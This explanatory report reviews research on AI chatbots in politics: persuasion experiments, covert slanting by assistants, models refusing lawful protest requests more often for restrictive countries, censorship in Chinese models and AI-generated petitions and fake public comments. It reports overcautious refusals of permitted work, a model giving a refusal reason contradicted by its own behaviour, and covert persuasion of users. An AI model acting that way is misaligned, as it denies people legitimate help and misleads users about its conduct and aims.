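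| United States | Harris | 3.1 points | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 points | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 points | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 points | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 points | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 points | 2.2 to 10.3 |

These gaps include the effects of both chatbots, which moved people in opposite directions. The pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris's share by 2.1 percentage points from what the same people had said before the conversation, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's by 1.4 points.

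The effect on a real election would also depend on how many people talked with such a chatbot. Pew's survey found that 8 percent of adults used chatbots for election information. If the same share of voters talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, an effect of 2.1 points would change about 17 votes in every 10,000, or about 6 if only a third of the effect lasted until Election Day. That could decide a very close race, but only if all those conversations favored the same candidate.

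A change in opinion may not lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that persuasive conversations with a chatbot raised the share of British adults who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were no better than the rest at getting signatures. An experiment that measures only opinions may therefore be a poor guide to what people will do.

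Because experiments use different scales, researchers often express a shift in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. If a conversation shifts opinions by 0.36 standard deviations and answers follow a bell curve, a random person who had the conversation will be closer to the chatbot's position than a random person who didn't about 60 percent of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. For a shift of 0.14 it is 54 percent, and for 0.03 it is 51 percent.

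### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, covering more than 91,000 conversations between British adults and 19 models on 707 political issues. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and compared participants' opinions with those of a control group. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinions by 9.4 points out of 100. One version of GPT-4o moved them by 11.8 points. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's initial effect remained.

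In these experiments, giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point to its persuasive effect, although many people worry about chatbots tailoring their arguments in this way. Telling the model to use facts and evidence helped much more. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. In a Canadian study by Lin and colleagues, a pro-Poilievre chatbot raised his share of intended votes by 7.2 points when it could use facts, but by only 2.5 when it was told to avoid them.

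Across the British experiments, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points. With these combinations, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent of those were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in the average conversation.

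The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. A model that produces many claims quickly probably just gets more of them wrong. So a company could correct the errors without making the model much less persuasive, and an accurate chatbot could still shift opinions a great deal.

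Experiments with newer models also suggest that volume matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that recent models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

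### When people only want information

Most people who bring politics to an assistant want information or help with writing and documents, rather than a debate. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of real conversations, found that these tasks made up 89.5 percent of users' political messages. For these people, the main concern is that the assistant's answers will have a slant they didn't ask for.

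In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) secretly gave GPT-3.5 a liberal or conservative slant and asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to use the model to learn about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage. About 81 percent started by asking what the topic was. On topics that conservatives usually support, both Democrats and Republicans became less favourable after using the liberal model than after using a neutral one. Democrats became more favourable after using the conservative model.

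The participants also played the mayor of a city and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They discussed their initial budget with the model and then made a final decision. On average, Democrats who used the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans' services 5.5 points more. Republicans who used the liberal model gave education 5.0 points more and cut public safety by 6.6 points. Participants who noticed the model's slant were still influenced by it.

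The shifts were large, but the researchers had written the slant into the model's instructions and chosen topics that few people knew about. The results show what a heavily biased assistant could do. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports a Yale experiment on the slant an ordinary model might have by default. In it, 1,912 Americans read factually accurate summaries, from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o, of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 for ethnic studies courses. The participants then gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

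On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), people who read Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and those who read GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. Telling the model to frame the events in a liberal way raised the average to 3.67, and telling it to use a conservative framing lowered it to 3.36. Compared with Wikipedia, the default summaries shifted the average about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones.

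This is fairly weak evidence of an effect on voters. When the researchers analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries made no significant difference in any group. Participants read prepared texts about two events and did not ask the model questions. The experiment shows that the two sets of summaries led to different opinions, but it can't establish which set was more slanted, because Wikipedia is not a perfectly neutral standard.

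### What happens in everyday use

The best test outside a survey is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three states to use it. After four weeks, they had the assistant start arguing against some people's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They instructed it to do so only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used the ordinary assistant for all eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

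Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion changed the result by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points. The open conversation moved people by only about an eighth of the opinion scale, but many of them probably had no firm view, so a small shift in opinion was enough to change their vote.

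The covert version of the assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. People who did see its arguments changed their views only slightly, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a full discussion. Users of the covert version were also more likely to find the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it.

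These results are reassuring about an assistant that brings up politics unprompted in a conversation about holiday plans, but less so about civic questions, because someone who asks about a candidate has already raised the subject. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some people a favourable view of the subject and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

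The field experiment may overstate or understate how far an assistant could shift opinions. The researchers chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Views on a presidential candidate would probably move less. But a company determined to influence its users could train a model to persuade, rather than only instruct it to, and could slant its answers on many subjects at once.

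### What people learn from asking

A change of opinion can also be a sign of learning. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared chatbots with web search as ways to learn about politics. Its 1,147 British participants looked into two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19). Some used GPT-4o, Claude or Mistral, and the others used a search engine. Participants rated how far they agreed with a set of true and false statements before and after their research.

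Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones. The estimated difference between the groups was less than a tenth of the gain from doing the research. The experiment found no clear difference between the two methods, but the estimate is uncertain enough that either could have a modest advantage. People who used a chatbot finished in about 18 minutes instead of 20.

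Doing research also made people's views slightly more progressive, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. This makes slant harder to identify, because people may change their minds in response to the facts they find or to sources that both tools share.

In a separate experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic and found no clear effect on what people learned. This need not conflict with the large shifts in other experiments, because people can change their minds about a policy without getting any facts wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, cautions that the research covers one country, one election and short sessions with a few models. Well-documented subjects such as climate change are also easier for a model than the recently changed voting rules that assistants often got wrong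 in the ISD audit.

### Intent, slant and false claims

The largest measured effects come from chatbots that someone has told to persuade, so the most important safeguard is to control who can give that instruction. A company should not have its own assistant promote a candidate or policy, and should tell users when another organisation has given a chatbot a political purpose. If our resident asks for the best argument against the shelter, the assistant can write it but should say that it presents one side. Velez and colleagues note that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion by giving an assistant the same prompts over time and checking whether its answers become more political.

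Company rules do less to constrain a campaign that runs its own model. In the British experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had a small open model generate at least 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the most persuasive. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as one version of GPT-4o.

An unnoticed slant needs a different response, because it may be unintentional and users can't be expected to correct for it. Companies have to look for it in their own models' answers. The assistant can also make a slant easier to spot. When the resident asks about the two lawyers running for judge, it could cover the same points for both and cite a source for each point. She would then see if it had found three criticisms of one lawyer and none of the other.

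*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a general warning before a persuasive conversation with an AI gave people some protection. But a warning can also make people resist accurate information. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT corrected common misconceptions about economics. The corrections had 28 percent less effect when people were first told that the model was biased against their party.

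False claims can mislead a voter even if the assistant has no slant and hasn't been told to persuade. An assistant can reduce this risk by checking its claims and making fewer of them. Four sourced facts about each candidate for judge would serve the resident better than 25 claims she has no time to check, even if the longer answer would be more convincing.

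## How do assistants respond to people who want to protest?

An assistant will probably write our resident a flyer against the bus cut, but it is much more likely to refuse a request for one against the king of Thailand, even if an American company made the model.

The main evidence comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is an independent body that rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both, funds the Board through a trust but had no role in the study.

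### How the Oversight Board ran its test

In March 2026 the Board sent seven requests to ten models from six companies. Two were for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion, including whether there were good reasons to join a protest. The last two were for a limerick endorsing violence against the authorities and an argument justifying it.

Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and Freedom House, a nonprofit that scores countries on political freedom, rates them "not free". Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or rarely enforce them, and Freedom House rates them "free". The researchers chose four targets in each place, such as the president by name and the government as a whole, and made every request five times from an internet address in Australia.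 They collected 13,524 answers and used software to identify the refusals. They counted a flyer as a refusal if it praised its target or was neutral about it.

The models refused 34 percent of requests for critical material about the restrictive countries, compared with 14 percent for the free ones. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 2.75 to 27, probably because the study covered only ten places.

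The table shows refusal rates for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Free countries | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Only some of the models show the gap. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of the requests wherever the protest was. Google's two models differed by 30 points on requests about restrictive countries, so a single company policy is unlikely to explain the results.

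Local speech laws can't explain all of the refusals. Taiwan is a free country, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan and 7.5 percent of those about the other free countries. It may have learned to treat anything connected with China as sensitive.

Most models also refused flyers more often than limericks. A limerick only criticises, whereas a flyer can bring people onto the street.

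### Why a model's stated reason is poor evidence

Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer against President Erdogan of Turkey. In one refusal it said, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, so it was not following its own rule.

A model's explanation for refusing can be plausible without describing the real cause, as can a chatbot's reasons for its voting advice. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the Thai king, it cited lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting a monarch. Google may have trained it to respect such laws, but the refusal could also come from its training data, which probably contains many news reports that link the king with prosecutions.

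Some refusals depend on instructions that users can't see. SpeechMap, a volunteer project that tracks how models handle controversial requests, gave one version of Grok 4 Fast a score of 77.9 percent, well below the usual level for xAI's models. xAI then changed the system prompt, and the score rose to 97.9 percent.

Training data can also shift a model's answers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes research in which a version of Llama 2 was trained further on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. Nearly 80 percent of the time, its answers were then more favourable to Beijing than the original model's. The researchers also found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The Oversight Board asked only in English, so state media may have had less influence on its results.

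Suzor, a member of the Board, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by companies could explain many of the effects, even without deliberate censorship. Osmonbekov reports that Meta declined to comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

### What the Board's figures leave open

The Board warns that people who want to demonstrate in Brisbane against events in China or Saudi Arabia may get less help from AI. This is plausible, but the Board did not test it directly. Its flyer request began "There is a protest in", followed by the name of the country, with no mention that the user was in Australia. A reasonable reading of the request for Thailand is that the user would hand out the flyer in Bangkok, where people could go to prison for it. To test the warning, researchers would have to request a flyer for a march in Brisbane against events in one of these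 countries.

When asked about joining a protest, models declined to give an opinion 41 percent of the time for free and restrictive countries alike. When they did answer, their answers about restrictive countries were more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest. DeepSeek's models and Llama 4 Maverick accounted for most of the difference. The models' reasoning mentioned risk in 57 percent of these answers about restrictive countries and 12 percent of those about free countries.

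People can be imprisoned for protesting even when they have good reasons to protest. The Board asked for only a yes or a no, so some of the noes were probably warnings about danger rather than judgments of the cause. The models were also less likely to recommend supporting restrictive governments. But a user who gets only "no" can't tell whether it is a safety warning or a defence of the regime.

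The Board tested the models through APIs with the cloud providers' safety filters turned off, so people using the apps may get different responses. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that the ChatGPT and Gemini websites moderate sensitive content more strictly than the APIs do. The newest model the Board tested dates from February 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several more. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the models that came out late in the year.

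### Explaining a cause and campaigning for it

Models have also been more willing to explain a controversial view than to help people spread it. In August and September 2025, The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, gave each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial requests. Of these, 24 were for the arguments behind a view and 40 were for a Facebook post promoting one. The subjects included reparations for slavery, transgender athletes and who was to blame for the war in Ukraine.

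Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied every set of arguments, but Claude wrote only 58 percent of the posts, GPT-5 68 percent and Gemini 85 percent. Grok 4 wrote all the posts. The models were much more willing to write posts than in the think tank's first test in February 2024, when Anthropic's model wrote none and Google's wrote a third. The think tank made each request only once and used a different number of prompts each year, so small differences mean little.

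The Future of Free Speech's *New Report* (2025) describes a related Princeton study in which some models, when asked for a post opposing a view, wrote one supporting it 22 percent of the time. An organiser would easily notice a refusal or a complete reversal, but might not notice that an assistant had softened the demands in a long leaflet.

Chinese models restrict even basic information about protest and dissent. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models from 2023 and 2025 145 questions about Chinese politics, including events the government had censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the questions, and the other five refused less than 3 percent. DeepSeek refused about 36 percent and gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time. One Chinese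 model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability can't explain it. China requires companies to keep their models from producing content that undermines the state or social stability. Pan and Xu consider this a likely cause, but caution that their comparison can't prove it.

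To better identify why models refuse, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, kept each request the same except for the country or the kind of political activity. Chinese models refused more often when the activity was in China than when it was in a foreign or fictional place. They also refused requests for help organising people more often than requests for help expressing an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. General caution about politics would not produce this pattern. The pattern matches earlier research on Chinese censors, who often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

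### What a good answer contains

Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, protects peaceful protest as part of the right of peaceful assembly. A government may restrict an assembly only by law, and only as far as necessary to protect national security, public safety, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in 2020 that protesters don't lose this protection just because the organisers failed to notify the authorities, and that violence by a few people doesn't make the whole assembly violent.

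Our resident mostly needs her city's rules, though these principles are useful to someone whose government bans marches. In the United States, a city may regulate the time, place and manner of a protest but may not forbid one because of its message. A small group on the sidewalk often needs no permit, while a march that closes a street usually does. Rules vary by city, so the assistant should check the city's website.

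Suppose the council will vote on November 17 on whether to end evening buses, and the resident expects about 40 people outside City Hall. With her facts and the city's permit page, an assistant could write:

> **Save our evening buses**
>
> On Tuesday, November 17, the council votes on ending all buses after 7 p.m. People who work late would lose their ride home. Join us outside City Hall at 5:30 p.m., an hour before the meeting.
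>
> According to the city's permit page, linked here, groups of under 50 need no permit if they leave the sidewalk clear. You need one for a loudspeaker and have to apply by November 10. I'd ask two or three people to act as stewards, to keep the entrance open and talk to the police if there's a problem.

The flyer comes first because she asked for it. It leaves out the council's reasons because nobody expects a flyer to argue both sides. The notes cover only what could go wrong at a protest of this size.

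A larger or tenser protest calls for more advice. Participants should know what could get them arrested, such as staying after the police order the crowd to leave, and carry a lawyer's number on paper. Organisers should plan exits, first aid and a meeting point for people who get separated, and ask before posting photographs that show faces. In a country where the police go after protesters, the assistant should point out that the authorities might obtain a record of the conversation. For a protest of 40 people outside City Hall, most of this advice is unnecessary and would make the permit deadline easier to miss.

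### Peaceful protest that breaks the law

Suppose the council ends the evening buses anyway, and 20 residents plan to sit in the road outside the depot. This is civil disobedience, meaning deliberate, public and nonviolent lawbreaking for a cause. The Human Rights Committee says the right of peaceful assembly can cover it, but the police may still make arrests under local law.

Models often decline to help people break rules, even bad ones. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested models including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 on requests to get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allowed a justified exception. The models declined 75.4 percent of these requests. In most cases they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience but still declined. This figure doesn't measure how often models refuse to help with sit-ins, because civil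 disobedience was only one of 34 kinds of reason in the test and many cases involved landlords or employers.

If the assistant helps with the sit-in, the residents may end up with criminal records, and uninvolved drivers will be late. If it only warns them, they learn what they risk but may not think to leave a lane open for ambulances. If it declines, they will probably go ahead without knowing the likely charge, which is more dangerous for them and everyone else on the road.

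If residents are planning to block a road illegally in protest, the assistant should explain the law and the likely penalties, help them keep people safe, and write their public statement, then leave them to decide whether to break the law. It should not work out which junction would trap the most traffic, because that would do more harm to people who never agreed to it. AI companies' terms generally require users to obey local law, but explaining a penalty or helping to keep a lane clear doesn't help anyone commit an offence.

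Pattison and colleagues want models to consider whether a rule is just, but they chose rules that a moderate observer would immediately see as unjust, which isn't true of a bus timetable. If the assistant helped only with causes it agreed with, opponents of the shelter might get less safety advice than supporters of the buses.

### A user in a country that jails protesters

An activist in Bangkok and a Thai student in Brisbane could both ask an assistant for a flyer criticising the king. In Thailand, insulting the king carries three to 15 years in prison for each offence. The assistant should first ask where the user plans to hand it out.

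If the protest is in Brisbane, refusing to write the flyer would deny the student lawful help and protect almost nobody. The assistant should write it and mention that photographs from the protest could cause the student trouble on a trip home.

An assistant has to warn the activist in Bangkok before writing the flyer, because even the conversation could become evidence. The warning takes only a few lines, though an exaggerated one could scare people away from safer kinds of protest. Helping could contribute to a long prison sentence for the activist, or for a volunteer who hands out copies without knowing the law. But declining doesn't remove that danger, since the activist can write a flyer by hand. Declining also makes a foreign company help enforce a ban that violates international standards on free expression.

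If the activist understands the risk and still wants the flyer, the assistant should write it, leave out volunteers' names, and advise the activist to tell every volunteer about the penalty. If local law prevents a company from providing this help, the company should say so. The Oversight Board recommends telling users which country's restriction caused a refusal. That notice should come from the company, because the model's explanation may be wrong.

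### Counter-protests and threats

Suppose opponents of a shelter have announced a rally for Saturday, and its supporters ask for help with a counter-protest. Both groups have the right to assemble, and the police should protect both. Helping the supporters puts more people in the same place and makes a scuffle more likely, but declining would favour whichever group organised first. The assistant should write a flyer as good as the one it would write for the opponents, and suggest a separate spot and stewards to keep the groups apart. It should not help either group block the other's way in.

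Later in the same conversation, a supporter asks for the home address of the woman organising the rally, so that 20 people in masks can stand outside her house at midnight. The purpose is now to frighten her, and helping would harm her and her family. A warning about arrest might protect the supporter but would do little for her. Refusing denies the supporter nothing he has a right to. The assistant should refuse this part, say why, and offer to keep helping with Saturday's plans, because ending the conversation would also end its help with the lawful protest.

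In the Board's test, models refused more than 90 percent of requests to justify or satirise violence, but those requests mentioned violence openly. A plan that becomes threatening over ten messages is harder to detect. Claude also did slightly worse in Anthropic's election tests when a harmful plan emerged step by step.

An assistant can also mistake ordinary protest for a threat. "We'll fight them all the way" is common protest language, and a daytime picket near an official's home is legal in some towns and illegal in others. When the purpose of a protest is unclear, the assistant should ask what the group plans to do there.

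## Does AI help make petitions and letters to officials more effective?

When the petition site Change.org gave its users an AI writing tool, their petitions became longer and better written but attracted no more support, and possibly less. There is less evidence about letters to officials. In one experiment, legislators replied to AI-written letters almost as often as to human-written ones, but a reply doesn't mean the letter changed anyone's mind.

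### The Change.org study

For *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) collected 1.5 million petitions posted on Change.org between 2022 and 2024. In 2023 the site added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that turns a short description of a cause into a draft petition. It launched the tool fully in the United States, Britain and Canada in October, and ten weeks later in Australia.

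The researchers used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a place that got the tool and subtracts the change over the same weeks in a place that didn't. Comparing only American petitions before and after the launch would not isolate the tool's effect, because signatures also rise and fall with the news and the season.

To take an invented example, suppose 30 percent of American petitions reached ten signatures before the launch and 27 percent did afterwards, while the Australian share rose from 28 to 29 percent. Had the American share followed the Australian trend, it would have risen by 1 point. It fell by 3 instead, so the estimated effect of the tool is a fall of 4 points:

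effect = (27 − 30) − (29 − 28) = −4

The two countries can start from different levels, but the method assumes that their shares would have moved in parallel without the tool. Corpus and colleagues found that the trends had been similar before the launch, which makes the assumption plausible for the ten weeks in question but can't prove it.

| Measure | Estimated effect of having the tool | 95% confidence interval |
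|---|---|---|
| Length of the median petition | 55 words longer | 49 to 62 |
| Reading level | 1.5 school grades higher | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Average similarity between petitions, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.055 higher (9 percent) | 0.051 to 0.059 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | 1.1 points lower | 4.1 lower to 1.9 higher |
| Share reaching ten signatures | 4.65 points lower | 7.74 to 1.55 lower |

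The median petition had about 110 words before the tool was available, so 55 more is a big increase. Verbs such as "implement" and "establish" also became much more common in titles. The fall in first comments could easily be due to chance, but the fall in signatures probably isn't. That fall is also large, since only about 28 percent of all petitions ever reach ten signatures.

Bad writing doesn't explain the result. The researchers had people rate 417 petitions, about half of them written before the tool was introduced. The later petitions scored 0.96 standard deviations higher for writing quality and 0.86 higher for persuasiveness. With a quality gap that large, a random later petition would be rated higher than a random earlier one about three times in four. The number of people starting petitions did not rise, so an influx of less skilled writers doesn't explain the result either.

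### Why better writing didn't bring more signatures

Corpus and colleagues offer three possible explanations. First, the tool may improve the prose but not the substance. It works from a short description, so it can't supply details the description leaves out, such as which crossing is dangerous or who was hurt there, and titles did become slightly less specific after the launch. Second, readers may distrust text that sounds like AI, though the researchers have some doubts about this because Change.org did not tell readers that AI might have written a petition. Third, people who put little work into a petition may feel that it isn't theirs and do less to share it. Most signatures come through friends, social networks and news coverage, so less sharing could matter a great deal, but the study has no data on it.

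Before the AI writing tool was introduced, petitions that raters considered well written were more likely to get a comment, but afterwards they were not. Good writing may have been a sign that the author cared enough to work on the text and then promote the petition. If so, a tool that gives everyone good writing makes it useless as a sign of that effort, and does not replace the effort itself.

The study measures the effect of having access to the tool, which not everyone used. The researchers estimate that people with access used it for over half of their petitions. If the tool affected only those petitions, the share of them reaching ten signatures would have fallen by about 8 or 9 percentage points.

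The evidence that the tool did harm is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. The main comparison relies on Australia, where a national referendum in October 2023 might have affected petitions. But Corpus and colleagues got similar results when they compared the United States with a weighted mix of Australia, New Zealand and India. They also found that among people who wrote one petition before the tool and another with it, the share receiving a comment fell from 30 to 25 percent. Second petitions also did worse among people who had the tool both times, so this drop adds little evidence of harm.

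Signature counts are also an imperfect measure of success. Ten signatures may be enough to persuade a council to repaint a crossing, while a petition with 100,000 can fail. The study can't show whether any petition changed a decision, and it tested only one tool from 2023, which wrote a draft from very little input. An assistant that first asks the user a few good questions might do better. By early 2026, however, some visitors to Change.org's home page saw only a text box that starts the AI tool.

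### How officials respond to machine-written letters

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran an experiment in 2020, which they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote letters on six issues, from both the left and the right, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote new letters based on theirs. The researchers sent about 7,200 state legislators 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by the model, and counted the replies.

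Legislators answered 17.3 percent of human-written letters and 15.4 percent of AI-written ones, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. The response rates were virtually identical for letters on gun control and health, but on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the rate for AI-written letters was up to 4 percentage points lower. Some of the AI-written letters had obvious flaws, such as one from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father.

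The experiment showed that a model could produce letters that legislators' offices took for real ones, and current models write far better than GPT-3. It provides much less evidence about whether such letters work, because an office may send a polite reply to anyone who writes, and Kreps and Kriner did not measure whether a letter changed a vote.

In a later experiment reported in *Whose Voice Counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026), people drafted public comments on a policy with and without AI. At every level of education, people found the writing easier with AI, and the comments they wrote with it got higher ratings. But AI did not help them understand the policy any better, so someone could submit an impressive comment and be unable to answer a question about it at the hearing.

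Federal rulemaking provides better evidence of what officials use. When an American agency proposes a rule, anyone may comment, and the agency has to respond to significant points. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) matched 42.3 million comments with the final rules. Among comments linked to a provision the agency had changed, about 11 percent had wording that went directly into the rule. For newly added provisions, the figure was 26 percent. Language models did the matching, and when people checked a sample of the direct matches, they confirmed 80 percent.

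Spangher and colleagues also asked several models to comment on 558 proposals. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' points matched a point made by a real person. The models commented on nearly every provision, while people concentrated on the few that mattered to them. About 5 percent of the models' points opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30 percent of the human points. Arguments from experience made up 0.8 percent of GPT-5 mini's points, compared with 5.8 percent of the human points.

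In some runs the researchers supplied studies, statutes and other facts taken from human comments, but the gap remained. No run included a user with her own story to tell. A resident who types only "write a comment against this rule" may get a similarly broad, moderate text that suggests small changes to a rule she wants the agency to drop.

### Comments in other people's names

In June 2025 the air quality agency for much of Southern California voted 7 to 5 against charging fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. According to the magazine Planning, the agency contacted about 175 of the apparent senders, and three of the five who answered said they had not sent an email.

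Five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI, and the agency never concluded that AI had written the emails. CiviClick denies sending any without consent. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But the same story, reprinted by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, also mentions pressure from a federal prosecutor, who had threatened to challenge the fees in court, and from many people at the meeting who objected to the cost.

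In the San Francisco Bay Area, a business-backed group used a similar platform, Speak4, to send emails to another air agency. The Sierra Club, which campaigns for clean air rules, reports in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign targeting clean air rules* (2026) that the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed at least 10 of the emails went out in people's names without their consent.

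New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, reviewed all 17,419 comments on an air permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns* that about 60 percent were copies of one supportive form letter, sent from about 9,000 internet addresses. About 4,700 others, most of them opposed, came from 17 addresses. One computer sent 22 comments in the names of officials, local governments and organisations, and several of the officials said they had not written or authorised them.

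Torrez has not said who was responsible. Nobody has shown that AI wrote any of these comments, and copying a form letter doesn't require it. Many of the 9,000 addresses could belong to real supporters who pressed a button on the developer's website, although some residents said that after canvassers approached them, their names appeared on letters without their permission.

People also faked public comments long before chatbots. In 2017, one student used a script to send the Federal Communications Commission about seven million comments supporting net neutrality, and a campaign against it generated more than eight million. Only 6 percent of the comments were unique, which made the fraud easy to spot. A language model can word every message differently, so officials can't rely on repeated wording to spot fakes.

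No one knows how often this happens. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, a post written by Claude, reports that an AI detector classed 131 of 144 comments from two recent FCC proceedings as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. But these were technical proceedings that attracted mainly companies and trade groups, and a campaign that wants to look like a popular movement would choose an issue with more public attention.

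### Helping one person or inventing a crowd

A council learns from its mail how many people care about an issue and how strongly. AI help with spelling, structure or translation doesn't distort either. A letter sent in the name of someone who never agreed to it inflates the count. When one organiser generates 200 different letters, the council may also think that 200 people each took the time to write one, and so overestimate how strongly they care.

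A reasonable test is whether each message comes from a real person who holds the view, has read the text and has chosen to send it, and whether any personal details are true. The test doesn't depend on how much of the wording came from AI, so a disabled resident could have an assistant write an entire letter from her notes.

California has taken a similar approach. A law signed on September 30, 2026, prohibits knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a person contacted a government agency. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) expressly allows people to use AI for their own participation in several kinds of public proceedings, if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft, proposed adding that protection. Two civil liberties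 groups opposed the draft, arguing that it would hinder participation and do little about fraud.

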